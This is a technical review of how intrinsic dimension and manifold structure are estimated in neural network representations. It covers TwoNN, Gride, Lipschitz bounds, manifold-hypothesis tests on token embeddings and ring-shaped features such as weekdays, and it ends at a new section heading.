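In 2017 Facco and colleagues introduced TwoNN, which needs only the distances r₁ and r₂ from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. Suppose that the points around a given point are spread evenly in d dimensions. The nearest neighbour is then equally likely to be anywhere inside the ball of radius r₂. The chance that it lies within r₂/μ of the centre is the smaller ball's share of the volume, which is (1/μ)^d. The ratio r₂/r₁ therefore exceeds μ with probability μ^(−d), so

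P(r₂/r₁ ≤ μ) = 1 − μ^(−d)

The formula doesn't contain the density of the points, so the density can vary across the dataset as long as it is roughly constant within each small ball.

It follows that ln(r₂/r₁) has an exponential distribution with mean 1/d. The maximum-likelihood estimate from n points with ratios μ₁, …, μₙ is

d̂ = n / Σ ln μᵢ

For the ratios 1.05, 1.10, 1.02, 1.20 and 1.08, the logarithms are 0.049, 0.095, 0.020, 0.182 and 0.077. They add up to 0.423, so the estimate is 5/0.423, or about 11.8.

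An exponential distribution has a standard deviation equal to its mean, so the average of n logarithms has a relative error of 1/√n. The standard error of d̂ is therefore roughly d/√n, which is about 5 in this example but only 0.2 for 10,000 points and a dimension of 20. The calculation treats the ratios as independent, which is not quite right because nearby points share neighbours. With very few points, the estimate is also too high on average, by a factor of n/(n − 1), or 25 per cent for five points.

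When two points are identical, r₁ is zero and the ratio is undefined. This happens at the embedding layer of many language models, where all texts ending in the same token have the same vector at their last position.

### Larger neighbourhoods

An older estimator, which Levina and Bickel published in 2004, uses the distances T₁, …, T_k from a point to its k nearest neighbours:

d̂(x) = [ (1/(k − 1)) Σ ln(T_k/T_j) ]⁻¹

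where the sum runs over j from 1 to k − 1. If the four nearest neighbours are at distances 2.00, 2.10, 2.20 and 2.31, the three logarithms average 0.096 and the estimate is 10.4. To combine the points, researchers often average 1/d̂(x) and invert the result. With k = 2 this gives the TwoNN formula.

The generalised ratios estimator (Gride), from 2022, compares two neighbours that are both further away, usually the j-th and the 2j-th. Their ratio μ has the density

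f(μ) = d(μ^d − 1)^(j−1) / ( B(j, j) μ^(d(2j−1)+1) )

where B is the beta function, a constant for a given j. A computer finds the d that makes the observed ratios most likely. With j = 1, Gride is TwoNN again. For larger j there is a simple way to see what it measures. A ball that contains twice as many points has about twice the volume, so its radius is larger by a factor of 2^(1/d). The factor is 2 in one dimension, 1.07 in ten and 1.007 in a hundred. Ratios close to 1 therefore mean a high dimension, and a small change in the ratio can mean a large change in the estimate.

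Using larger neighbourhoods makes dimension estimates less sensitive to noise. A slightly blurred line looks two-dimensional from very close up, because the nearest neighbours differ mainly by the blur, but it looks like a line from further away. Huang, Chen and Chung (2026), in *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle*, tested this on 24 artificial shapes of known dimension, using an estimator that combines distances with angles. When the estimator used the distance to the nearest neighbour, its average error rose from 6.8 per cent on clean data to 27.7 per cent when the noise was 40 per cent of the typical spacing between neighbours. With the 5th and 10th neighbours instead, the error was higher on clean data, at 9.4 per cent, but rose only to 17.6 per cent. However, larger neighbourhoods require the density to be constant, and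 the shape nearly flat, over a wider region.

### The rise and fall across layers

In 2019 Ansuini and colleagues applied TwoNN to the layers of convolutional image classifiers. The estimated dimension rose in the early layers, then fell towards the output. Networks with lower estimates in the last hidden layer tended to be more accurate on new images. In 2023 Valeriani and colleagues found an early peak in transformers for images and proteins, followed by a valley and less consistent signs of a second peak. They looked at only one language model.

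In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) studied five language models, OPT, Llama 3, Pythia, OLMo and Mistral, in versions with 6.5 to 8 billion weights. Each has 32 layers and representations of 4,096 numbers. From each of three text collections they drew 50,000 sequences of 20 tokens, divided them into five sets of 10,000, and used Gride to estimate the dimension of the last token's representations at every layer. The estimates were on the order of 10, hundreds of times smaller than 4,096. In most of the models, the estimated dimension had a peak that began around layer 6 or 7 and was largely over by layer 20, while in OPT the peak ran from about layer 17 to layer 23. A second, usually lower peak appeared near the last layer.

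Two comparisons suggest that the main peak reflects something learned from language. When Cheng and colleagues shuffled the tokens of each collection, which keeps the word frequencies but destroys the grammar and meaning, the estimates stayed low in every layer. In saved versions of Pythia from different stages of training, the peak was absent at first and then grew. Probes for grammar and meaning also did poorly in layers before the peak and fairly well from the peak onward. Models whose peak started in an earlier layer were better at predicting text, though five models are a small sample for this claim.

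Later studies have found similar humps under other conditions. Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025), in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, gave multiple-choice questions to 28 open models and used all three estimators. The hump was clear in the MLP outputs, but the dimension changed more gradually in the running total after these outputs were added. In most models the peak was near the layer where a confident answer first emerged. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) applied TwoNN to 100-word sequences from Wikipedia. Every model had a peak in the middle layers, and OLMo, Pythia and Qwen had a second peak in later layers. Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, studied six smaller models, with 124 million to 1.5 billion weights, and estimated the dimension at 1 to 3 per cent of the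 number of entries in each vector. Mabrok takes this as confirmation that the representations lie on a smooth manifold, but the estimators return a number for almost any set of points, whether or not the points lie on a manifold.

A linear measure gives a similar but less regular picture. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the data vary most, and the number of directions needed to capture nearly all the variation is an estimate of the dimension. *Measuring Layer-wise Intrinsic Dimensionality of FFNs in LLMs via PCA* (2026) applied this method to the MLPs of 58 models. In 76 per cent of the models, this number, as a share of the available dimensions, was higher in the middle third of the layers than in the outer thirds. A randomly initialised Qwen2.5-3B showed no such rise in the middle layers, which agrees with Cheng and colleagues. But it needed about 91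 per cent of the available dimensions, whereas Gride's estimates for Pythia were lowest early in training. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they measured different models and different parts of the layer. They do show that a trained network may have a higher dimension than an untrained one by one measure but not by another.

### Why the true dimension cannot rise

*Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) argues that all these estimates are misnamed. A function is Lipschitz if, for some number L, it never increases the distance between two points by more than a factor of L. Most parts of a neural network have this property, including linear layers, the usual activation functions and normalisation. Standard attention has it if its inputs are bounded. Schulte and Rügamer prove that a Lipschitz function can't increase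 the dimension of its input.

The proof uses the pointwise dimension, which TwoNN, the k-neighbour estimator and Gride all aim to measure. If the share of the data within a distance r of a point x shrinks like r^d as r goes to zero, the pointwise dimension at x is d. More precisely, it is the limit of log(share)/log(r). In outline:

1. Take all inputs within a small distance ρ of x. The layer f sends them to points within Lρ of f(x).
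2. The share of outputs within Lρ of f(x) is therefore at least the share of inputs within ρ of x, which is about cρ^d for some constant c.
3. Write r for Lρ. The share of outputs within r of f(x) is then at least c(r/L)^d, which is a constant times r^d.
4. If the output had a dimension d′ larger than d, this share would shrink like r^d′. For small enough r, that is less than any constant times r^d, which contradicts step 3.

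The result applies to each layer in turn, so the dimension can never rise from one layer to the next. It also holds if the data lie on several separate manifolds, such as one for each type of image. Schulte and Rügamer checked this case too and found that in convolutional networks the estimates rose even within a single image category.

A few operations aren't Lipschitz, such as the gating that sends a token to the top few of many subnetworks. Such gating is unlikely to explain the rise in dimension, because it divides the inputs into finitely many regions, and if the network is Lipschitz within each region, the dimension still can't increase.

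### Bias in high dimensions

Distance-based estimators are known to underestimate high dimensions, and researchers have often described the resulting estimates as lower bounds. Suppose 10,000 points are spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball. A smaller ball at the centre that contains one point on average has a radius 10,000^(−1/d) times as large, which is 40 per cent of the full radius for d = 10 and 91 per cent for d = 100. At d = 100 the nearest neighbours are nearly as far away as the edge of the data, so most neighbourhoods extend past that edge and contain fewer points than the estimator's formula implies. Halving the distance to the nearest neighbour would require 2^d times as much data.

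Schulte and Rügamer demonstrated the bias with 5,000 points drawn uniformly from balls of known dimension. Both TwoNN and the k-neighbour estimator underestimated the dimension, and the error grew drastically as the true dimension increased. The estimates also rank the early layers of a convolutional network incorrectly, since they rise across these layers even though the theorem shows that the true dimension can't.

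One remedy for the bias is calibration, which means simulating samples of the same size from balls of many different dimensions and picking the dimension that best matches the data. Huang and colleagues did this for four convolutional networks, matching the distances between neighbours and the angles between the directions to them. Their estimates rose and fell in the same pattern as TwoNN's, but the level depended heavily on which properties of the angles they matched. The estimates at the peak were between 17 and 37 when they matched both the average angle and the spread of the angles, and between 115 and 248 when they matched only the spread.

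The lower figures may be underestimates. In simulated data with a true dimension of 70 and large differences in the vectors' lengths, the first version gave 23 and the second 67. But nobody knows the true dimension of the real layers. Estimates also differ widely for images of handwritten digits. TwoNN gives about 15 for images of the digit 3, but Huang and colleagues cite a method using diffusion models that gave between 66 and 152, depending on the digit.

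### What the estimators respond to

If the true dimension doesn't rise, something else must raise the estimates. Schulte and Rügamer looked for the cause in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B, using 10,000 Wikipedia prompts, and found that the distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts in the early layers, which raises the estimates. For example, if a text's first two neighbours are at distances 10 and 10.5, their ratio is 1.05, which gives an estimate of about 20. If both distances grow by 10, the ratio falls to 1.025 and the estimate doubles to about 40. Doubling both distances would leave the ratio and the estimate unchanged.

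Schulte and Rügamer then considered what might push the representations apart. The length of the vectors can't be the reason, because it is 4,096 numbers in every layer of these models. The angles between representations can't be the reason either, since the average cosine similarity hardly changed with depth (about 0.2 in Llama and Mistral and 0.8 in Pythia). The size of the representations (their distance from the origin) grew through the layers in step with the distances between neighbours, and they consider this expansion a very likely driver. But it can't be the whole explanation, because multiplying every representation by the same number doesn't change the ratios between distances. In the convolutional networks, the representations tended to get smaller with depth, but the estimates still rose.

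The closest match was with the way variance is distributed over directions. If pᵢ is the share of the total variance along the i-th principal direction, the von Neumann entropy is

S = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

If the variance is spread equally over ten directions, S = ln 10 ≈ 2.3. If one direction has 91 per cent of the variance and nine others have 1 per cent each, S is only 0.5. In the language models, vision transformers and convolutional networks, the entropy rose and fell through the layers much as the estimated dimension did. Schulte and Rügamer suggest that the estimates reflect this spread of variance. Their suggestion fits the growth in distances, because new variation in many directions would push all pairs of texts apart by similar amounts. But their evidence is only that the entropy and dimension curves look similar, and they leave a formal account of the connection to future work.

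### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem describes the limit as distances shrink to zero, which no sample comes close to reaching. If 10,000 points were scattered over a strip one metre long and a thousandth of a millimetre wide, the gaps between neighbours would be about a hundred times the strip's width, so TwoNN would report a dimension of about 1. If a layer then stretched the strip's width a million times, making it a square, TwoNN would report about 2. The true dimension is 2 before and after the stretch, which is Lipschitz with L equal to one million, so the theorem holds, but the rise in the estimate still reflects a real change in the data. A layer could also fold a long line back and forth until it almost filled a square. The estimate would again go from 1 to 2, although the true dimension would stay at 1.

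L drops out of the proof only as the radius ρ goes to zero, and a dataset can be far too small to get near that limit. Suppose the data have dimension 10, the share of inputs within ρ of a point is ρ¹⁰, and L = 100. At ρ = 0.0001, the inequality in step 2 gives an upper bound of only 20 on the dimension of the output, measured as log(share)/log(radius). A researcher would need about 10⁴⁰ inputs to find one neighbour that close. With 10,000 inputs, the nearest neighbour is at a distance of about 0.4, where the inequality gives no bound.

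The theorem also constrains transformers less than convolutional networks. It applies to the step from one complete layer to the next, but researchers studying transformers usually record a single token, whose representation depends on all the tokens it attends to in the previous layer. In a vision transformer, they often record a special token that starts out the same for every image and then collects information from the rest of the image. Its representations therefore start with dimension zero and can have a higher dimension one layer later. The dimension of the images is still an upper limit, but the theorem doesn't rule out an increase in the token's dimension from layer to layer.

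In a separate argument, Schulte and Rügamer go further for language models and conclude that the true dimension of the representations is zero in every layer. A model has a finite vocabulary and every prompt has a finite length, so there are only countably many possible prompts and representations. Any representation that occurs has some probability c above zero. A ball of radius r around it therefore contains at least a share c of the data, however small r is, and log(c)/log(r) goes to zero as r does. Strictly, this is also true of digital images, since pixels take only finitely many values. Schulte and Rügamer reply that pixels approximate a continuous scene, while there is nothing between one token and the next.

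This argument is correct, but it makes the true dimension useless for comparing the layers of a language model. Points on a very fine grid also have dimension zero, but it is usually more helpful to know whether the grid fills a line or a square. The estimators measure something better called the apparent dimension at a given scale. The rise and fall in this apparent dimension can be real, and the tests with shuffled text and untrained models show that the architecture alone doesn't produce it.

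The pattern's usefulness is harder to judge. *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models* (Cheng and Antonello, 2024) found a strong correspondence between a layer's estimated dimension and how well its representations predict brain responses to language. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) used representations of image captions and found that the best predictions came from layers after the high-dimensional phase. However, any two measures that peak somewhere in the middle of a network will correlate across its layers, and the entropy might correspond to prediction quality just as closely as the dimension does.

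Schulte and Rügamer propose that, at a minimum, a reliable estimator's output should never rise through Lipschitz layers. They add that passing this test isn't enough. An estimator that always returned zero would pass, for example. The strip shows that the test is also too strict for an estimator that has only a finite sample to work from. Before the stretch, the 10,000 points look like a line, and no calculation on them alone can reveal the missing dimension.

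### Clusters of the same word

Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) show in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* how strongly the estimated dimension depends on the sample. They compared nouns with prepositions in Qwen3-8B, using 10,000 Wikipedia passages for each type, cut off right after the noun or preposition. Nouns had the higher estimates in nearly every layer. But the sample contained more than 2,600 different nouns and only about 43 different prepositions. When they used 25 different words of each type, with 400 passages per word, prepositions had the higher estimates.

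This happens because representations of passages that end in the same word cluster together. If N passages are split equally among n final words, each word has m = N/n passages, so a point has at most m − 1 neighbours that end in the same word. The table shows the effect when Gride compares the 64th and 128th neighbours in a sample of 10,000.

| Different words | Passages per word | 64th neighbour | 128th neighbour | What the estimate describes |
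|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 400 | Can be the same word | Can be the same word | How one word varies with its context |
| 100 | 100 | Can be the same word | Must be another word | A mixture |
| 1,000 | 10 | Must be another word | Must be another word | How different words are arranged |

If the further of the two neighbours is the kth nearest, the switch begins at n = N/k, which is 78 words in this example. Osman and colleagues tested 11 levels of variety, from one noun to 10,000, at six scales from k = 16 to k = 512. The switch came at the predicted point each time, both in this model and in seven others. More variety lowered the estimate before the switch and raised it afterwards.

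The peak in the middle layers remained at all six scales and on both sides of the switch. A second, sharper peak in the last layers appeared only in the mixed condition, and Osman and colleagues conclude that it is an artefact. In ordinary text some words are very common and many occur only once, so the neighbourhoods in a random sample will be a mixture. The late peaks in OLMo, Pythia and Qwen may therefore have the same cause, which is worth checking.

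Osman and colleagues cite Schulte and Rügamer but don't answer the theorem. It describes the limit as distances shrink to zero, whereas their scales start at the 16th neighbour, and a pattern found at six finite distances may not hold in that limit. Their results do support a weaker claim, that the middle peak is a stable feature of the data at the distances a sample can resolve. They also add to the doubts about comparing levels, since an estimate of 15 can describe either one word in many contexts or many words at once.

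### Choices that change the estimate

An estimate of dimension is best reported together with the scale at which it was made. Cheng and colleagues varied the scale for each combination of model, text collection and layer, and picked a value by eye around which the estimate was stable. This is sensible for a single layer, but if the chosen scale differs between layers, some of the difference between their estimates may come from the difference in scale. A researcher can avoid this by using the same set of scales for every layer and plotting each layer's estimate against scale.

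Sample size also affects the scale, because neighbours are further apart when there are fewer points. Comparisons between layers or conditions should therefore use equal sample sizes. A researcher can check the effect of sample size by repeating the analysis on random halves and quarters of the data. If the estimate keeps rising as the sample grows, it hasn't reached a stable value, however small its standard error. Error bars should come from separate subsets, such as the five sets of 10,000 that Cheng and colleagues used. The ordinary bootstrap is unsuitable because it draws some points more than once, and a repeated point's nearest neighbour is its own copy, at distance zero.

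The last token is the usual choice for chatbot-style models because it is the only one that can draw on the whole text. The final word of each text can then affect the result, so comparisons between kinds of text should match the number of different final words and how often each occurs. Recording many tokens from the same passage would create clusters by passage instead. MLP outputs and the running total can behave differently, so the researcher also has to say which she measured.

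Shuffled text and untrained networks show whether a pattern depends on language and on training, but not whether the dimension estimate captures anything beyond the spread of variance. To test that, the researcher could generate normally distributed points with the same covariance as each layer's representations and estimate their dimension the same way. If these artificial layers showed the same rise and fall, the spread of variance would be enough to explain it, and she could report the entropy instead.

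## Testing the shape of a representation

Estimates of intrinsic dimension do not establish whether representations lie on a manifold. Many methods assume the manifold hypothesis, which holds that high-dimensional data lie on or near a smooth surface of much lower dimension. For example, UMAP, a popular program for plotting high-dimensional data in two dimensions, fits a manifold to any dataset, whether or not the data came from one.

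### Reach

The hypothesis that data lie on a low-dimensional manifold is testable only if it limits how large and how twisted the manifold may be. Otherwise, no finite dataset could contradict it. A curve is a one-dimensional manifold, and one that twists enough can pass through all 50,257 token embeddings in GPT-2.

Mathematicians limit the twisting with a number called the reach. It is the largest distance τ such that every point closer than τ to the manifold has only one nearest point on it. A circle of radius 3 has a reach of 3, because its centre is equally far from every point on the circle. Two parallel lines 2 units apart have a reach of 1, because a point midway between them is equally close to both. A curve with a sharp corner has a reach of zero. The reach is small if a surface bends tightly or if two parts of it nearly touch.

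Mabrok proposes that the representations in each layer of a language model lie on a smooth, connected manifold of low dimension, but sets no minimum reach or maximum volume. A model with a limited context can produce only finitely many representations, so a smooth closed curve, which is a one-dimensional manifold, can pass through all of them. No data could therefore refute the hypothesis as stated. Mabrok also reports curvature measurements that are consistent with a smooth manifold. These measurements could in principle be evidence against the hypothesis if someone specified beforehand how much curvature would be too much.

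### A test that nobody can run

Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan (2013), in *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis*, set limits on both volume and reach. Their work appeared in a mathematics journal in 2016. The researcher scales the data to fit inside a ball of radius 1, then chooses a dimension d, a volume V, a reach τ and a tolerated mean squared distance ε between the data and the manifold. With high probability, the algorithm returns whichever of these statements is true, or either one if both are:

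1. Some d-dimensional manifold with volume at most CV and reach at least τ/C has a mean squared distance of at most Cε.
2. No d-dimensional manifold with volume at most V/C and reach at least Cτ has a mean squared distance of at most ε/C.

The constant C depends only on d, but Fefferman and colleagues don't give its value. If C were 100 and the researcher chose ε = 0.02, the first statement would allow a mean squared distance of 2. Every point in the ball is within 1 of the centre, so a tiny sphere around the centre would meet that limit for any data, and the first statement would always be true.

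The theorem's main achievement is that the number of samples doesn't depend on the length of the vectors. It is of the order of

n = ( N ln⁴(N/ε) + ln(1/δ) ) / ε², where N = V ( 1/τ^d + 1/(ετ)^(d/2) )

and δ is the chance of a wrong answer. For a two-dimensional surface with V = 1, τ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, N is 1,100 and n is about 200 billion, ignoring constants. For ten dimensions, n is about 2 × 10²⁵. The number of arithmetic operations then grows exponentially with n, mainly because the algorithm tries out a huge number of ways to cover the possible manifold with small cylinders. These are worst-case figures, and ordinary data might need far fewer samples, but without C nobody can work out how many.

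Fitting a manifold to noisy data also takes a lot of data. *The Data Manifold under the Microscope* (2026) derives the sample size for a later method, published by Fefferman and others in 2018. The error is the largest gap between the fitted manifold and the true one, and the bound on it shrinks in proportion to (log n / n)^(1/d), where n is the number of samples and d is the manifold's dimension. Halving the bound in ten dimensions takes more than 1,000 times as much data. The bound also can't fall below a multiple of σ√D, where σ is the size of the noise in each coordinate and D is the length of the vectors. For vectors of 4,096 numbers, √D is 64, so the length of the vectors matters again when the data are noisy.

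### Counting tokens in a growing ball

Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, designed a test that runs in about 12 hours on an old desktop computer. They applied it to the token embeddings of four open models. For each token, the test works as follows:

1. Compute the distance from this token to every other token in the vocabulary.
2. Count how many tokens lie within a radius r, for a range of values of r.
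3. Plot the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of r. If the tokens fill d dimensions evenly, the count grows like r^d and the plot is a straight line with slope d.
4. Test whether the slope changes at some radius below the reach, using a significance threshold of 0.001.

On a manifold without edges, the slope should stay the same, so the test rejects what Robinson and colleagues call the manifold hypothesis if the slope changes significantly. This means that a shape with no irregularities can fail because it has edges, as a long, flat strip 1 unit wide does. Around a point in the middle of the strip, the area within distance r quadruples when r goes from 0.1 to 0.2, which gives a slope of 2. When r goes from 10 to 20, the ball extends past both edges and the area only doubles, which gives a slope of 1.

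Robinson and colleagues therefore added two tests with a more tolerant null hypothesis, the fibre bundle. This is a space that splits everywhere into a large-scale part and a small-scale part, each with a fixed dimension, like the strip's length and width. In such a space the slope can fall as r grows, but it can't rise. They test for a rise at a smaller and a larger radius, and a significant one rejects the hypothesis. A thread attached to a sheet would fail, because around a point on the thread the slope is 1 until the ball reaches the sheet, and then it rises.

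Three GPT-2 tokens illustrate the possible outcomes. The curve for "#" is straight, with a slope of about 53. The curve for "¢" bends once, at a radius of roughly 3.9, in a way compatible with a fibre bundle. The curve for "$" changes slope at 3.8 and again at 4.0, and the change at 4.0 conflicts with a fibre bundle. None reaches the 0.001 threshold, so the examples show only how the method works.

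Across the four vocabularies, the test gave these results:

| Model | Tokens | Reject manifold | Reject fibre bundle (smaller radius) | Reject fibre bundle (larger radius) | Median slope (smaller radius) | Median slope (larger radius) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 12 | 7 | 389 | 14 |
| Llemma-7B | 32,016 | 33 | 0 | 1 | 4,096 | 11 |
| Mistral-7B | 32,016 | 40 | 1 | 2 | 48 | 6 |
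| Pythia-6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 | 0 | 108 | 5 |

### Do the rejections refute the hypothesis?

A manifold has to be smooth at every point, so one genuine exception refutes the manifold hypothesis, even though the test doesn't reject it at more than 99.8 per cent of tokens in each model. Those tokens may also be irregular in ways the test has too little power to detect, and Robinson and colleagues stress that a failure to reject is uninformative.

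Many of these rejections could be false positives, however. If every token satisfied the null hypothesis, a threshold of 0.001 could still produce about 50 rejections among 50,257 tokens and 32 among 32,016. The observed counts are 68 and 54 for the two larger vocabularies and 33 and 40 for the smaller ones. According to a table caption, the smallest p-values account for multiple testing, but it is unclear from the caption whether the adjustment covers the whole vocabulary or only the several slope changes at one token. If it covers the vocabulary, all the rejections are strong evidence. Otherwise, a Bonferroni correction at the 0.05 level leaves rejections for two tokens in GPT-2 ("Xan" and "chemist"), three in Llemma, one in Mistral and one in Pythia. The only remaining rejection of the fibre bundle hypothesis would be for "Xan".

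Even on the harsher reading, each model has at least one rejection, which is all that the claim about manifolds requires. But the claim then depends on p-values of around one in a million or less, and p-values that small are sensitive to the assumptions behind the slope test. For instance, the counts in nested balls are cumulative, so the points on the plot aren't independent. Running the same procedure on artificial tokens from a known smooth manifold would show how often it wrongly rejects.

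Uneven density could cause false rejections. Suppose points lie along a straight line, 1 unit apart within a distance of 5 from some token and 0.1 units apart beyond that. The ball of radius 5 contains about 10 points and the ball of radius 10 contains about 110, so the slope between them is log 11 / log 2, or about 3.5. A straight line is a perfectly smooth manifold, but the test would reject even the fibre bundle hypothesis because the slope has risen from 1 to 3.5. The supporting theorem avoids this problem only because it describes very small radii, but token embeddings have few very close neighbours. At a slope of 53, increasing a ball's radius by only 1.3 per cent doubles the number of tokens in it, so most of a token's neighbours are at nearly the same distance.

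The slopes are hard to take literally. In Llemma, the median and both quartiles at the smaller radius are exactly 4,096, the length of the vectors. That looks like a ceiling on the estimate, and 32,016 points are far too few to estimate 4,096 dimensions. Robinson and colleagues also argue that the embeddings can't form a single manifold because the dimension varies from token to token. A connected manifold does have the same dimension everywhere, but estimates from so few neighbours would vary even if the true dimension didn't.

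The reach is part of the null hypothesis, and Robinson and colleagues chose its value by inspecting plots for a random sample of tokens. If the true reach is smaller, a smooth manifold with tight bends could produce the same rejections. They acknowledge this and conclude that the embeddings are either irregular or highly curved near the rejected tokens. That conclusion is well supported if the p-values are sound. It is weaker than the claim in the paper's title, but it still matters to anyone whose method assumes a gently curved surface.

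### Irregular tokens and unstable answers

According to the abstract in the conference proceedings, when one of two equivalent prompts contains an irregular token, the response to that prompt will "likely exhibit less stability". A poster for the paper makes the more cautious claim that irregular tokens may result in instabilities. Robinson and colleagues report no experiments on outputs in the paper and leave them to future work.

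Their theoretical support is a theorem about when irregularities in the embeddings persist in the output. If the embeddings lie within a manifold of dimension d, it requires a number of output tokens m with

2wd/ℓ < m ≤ w

where w is the length of the context and ℓ the length of the vectors. For GPT-2, w is 1,024 and ℓ is 768. With d = 389, the median slope at the smaller radius, m would have to be at least 1,038, which exceeds the context length, so the theorem doesn't apply. With d = 14, the median at the larger radius, 38 tokens are enough. Whether the theorem covers GPT-2 therefore depends on which estimate of the dimension is right.

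The theorem holds for "generic" transformers, meaning nearly all possible ones, but training might produce an exception. More importantly, it shows only that the irregular shape persists in the outputs, not that the outputs change abruptly. A smooth function can preserve a sharp corner in the shape formed by its inputs, even if small changes in input produce only small changes in output.

Robinson and colleagues also suggest that irregular tokens tend to have several meanings, citing "affect", "monitor" and "wins". Many ordinary English words have several meanings, so the suggestion needs a comparison with tokens that the test didn't reject. The researchers attribute the differences between Llemma and Mistral, which share a vocabulary, to how each model was trained. But two lists of 33 and 40 tokens picked at random from 32,016 would almost never overlap either.

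A straightforward experiment on outputs would be to pair each of the 68 GPT-2 tokens with an unrejected token of similar frequency and length, write equivalent prompts around both, and compare how much the model's predictions vary.

### Rings of days and months

The shape of a whole vocabulary is hard to test because nobody knows what shape to expect. Claims about single concepts are more specific. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that need at least two dimensions, such as the days of the week arranged in a ring.

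Any two one-dimensional features can be plotted together, so they first had to define when a two-dimensional feature is more than a pair of simpler ones. They call a feature reducible if, after some rotation and shift, its coordinates split into parts a and b that satisfy one of two conditions:

- a and b are statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might roughly be.
- The feature is a mixture, in which some inputs vary only in a while b stays at zero, and the rest never overlap with them. Separate directions for separate breeds of dog would be an example.

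A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift can split it. Points on a circle can still form a reducible feature. For example, four equally likely points at the corners of a square lie on a circle, but a suitable rotation gives them the coordinates (±1, ±1), which are two independent yes-or-no features. But with seven equally spaced points on a circle, one coordinate gives at least 1.95 bits of information about the other, however the researcher rotates them.

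Real data never satisfy such definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close a feature comes. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between a and b over all rotations:

S(f) = min I(a; b)

It is 0 for the square and 1.95 bits for the seven points. The mixture index is the largest share of inputs that fall inside a narrow band:

M(f) = max P( |v·f + c| < ε √𝔼[(v·f + c)²] )

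where the maximum is over all directions v and shifts c, and ε is 0.1. If half the inputs lie on one axis and half on another, the band around either axis contains at least half of them. For points spread evenly around a circle, the best band contains only about 22 per cent. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index.

Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find candidates. An autoencoder could describe a ring with two directions, but both would usually have to be active at once, which the sparsity penalty discourages. Instead, it tends to learn many similar directions, each for a small part of the ring. The researchers therefore grouped dictionary directions by cosine similarity, reconstructed the representations from one group at a time, and calculated the two indices on the main directions of variation. They found rings for the days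 of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century in GPT-2, and for days and months in Mistral 7B.

The weekday group in GPT-2 had a higher separability index and a lower mixture index than typical groups. This comparison helps identify unusual groups but doesn't provide a p-value. A permutation test could use the order of the points. If seven days were placed around a ring at random, the probability that they would be in calendar order, in either direction, would be 1/360. The weekday ring appeared in the second and third principal components, and a researcher who had searched ten pairs of components would have to multiply this probability by ten, giving about 0.028. For twelve months the probability is about 1 in 20 million, so even a wide search couldn't explain the order.

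These rings are compatible with some versions of the linear representation hypothesis. Each one lies in a plane. Engels and colleagues keep the idea that a representation is a sum of sparse features in nearly perpendicular directions, but they replace single directions with small subspaces.

### Why similar meanings form curves

The order of the points rules out chance, but a ring can appear without any special mechanism for it. Principal component analysis will always place the seven days on a ring in calendar order if their vectors all have the same length and the similarity of two days depends only on how far apart they are in the week, falling as that distance grows. These conditions would hold if, for example, neighbouring days occurred in similar texts.

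The statisticians Alexander Modell, Patrick Rubin-Delanchy and Nick Whiteley developed a more general account in 2025. They model a feature as having a value, such as a date or a colour, and ask how similarity between representations relates to distance between values. The core of the argument is short. Let two representations have length 1 and belong to values a small distance t apart, and suppose their cosine similarity is about 1 − at², with the same a everywhere. The squared distance between them is 2 minus twice the similarity, or 2at², so the distance is t√(2a). Adding up many small steps gives

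length along the curve = √(2a) × distance between the values

Straight-line distances don't have this property, because they cut across the bends. On a circle of radius 1, opposite points are 2 apart in a straight line but 3.14 apart along the circle. A researcher who wants to know how far apart two dates are in the model's representation should therefore measure along the curve.

The assumption that a is the same everywhere can be checked, and it may well be false. If the model represents Friday and Saturday as further apart than Wednesday and Thursday, the ring will be stretched around the weekend.

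### Moving a representation along its curve

A network may not use a shape even if the shape fits its representations well and we can explain why it arises. Engels and colleagues mention a U-shaped arrangement of the numbers from 0 to 100 that Hanna and others found in GPT-2 while studying the greater-than task. The U shape was clearly visible but turned out to have no causal role.

Engels and colleagues tested the rings with questions that involve counting forward through the week or the year. Suppose a model has to name the day two days after Monday. A researcher can change only the two coordinates in the plane of the ring, moving the point from Monday to Thursday, and let the remaining layers run. If the model uses the ring, its answer should change from Wednesday to Saturday. If it stores the day somewhere else and the ring is a by-product, the answer should stay the same. The team reports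 that interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B support the view that the rings are the basic unit of computation in these tasks.

One way to test whether a model treats the ring as continuous is to move a point to a position between two days. A network that uses the angle should shift gradually from one answer to the next, while one that has memorised seven separate positions could give any answer in between. Moving a point from one day exactly to another can't distinguish them, because both networks would respond the same way. Engels and colleagues examined this for the weekday ring in Mistral and concluded that it represents time as continuous. However, positions between days may never occur in ordinary text.

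Researchers at Anthropic studied a longer curve in 2025. Their model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, can continue text that has line breaks at a fixed width, so it has to track how many characters are already in the current line. They found that the representations of successive counts form a curve that winds through a few dimensions. On a straight line of the same overall extent, neighbouring counts would be hard to tell apart, and a separate direction for every count would take up far more dimensions. Attention heads rotate this curve relative to a similar one for the line width, so later layers can easily detect when the count is close to the width. When the researchers changed the position on the curve, the model's predictions of line breaks changed.

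Even a successful intervention does not show how the network calculates with the shape. Small networks trained to add numbers on a clock face also represent them on circles, and Engels and colleagues cite work that found two different algorithms in such networks. One adds the angles of the two numbers, while the other uses the midpoint between their positions. With either algorithm, moving a number to a new position on the circle changes the answer correctly.

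## Comparing the internals of two networks

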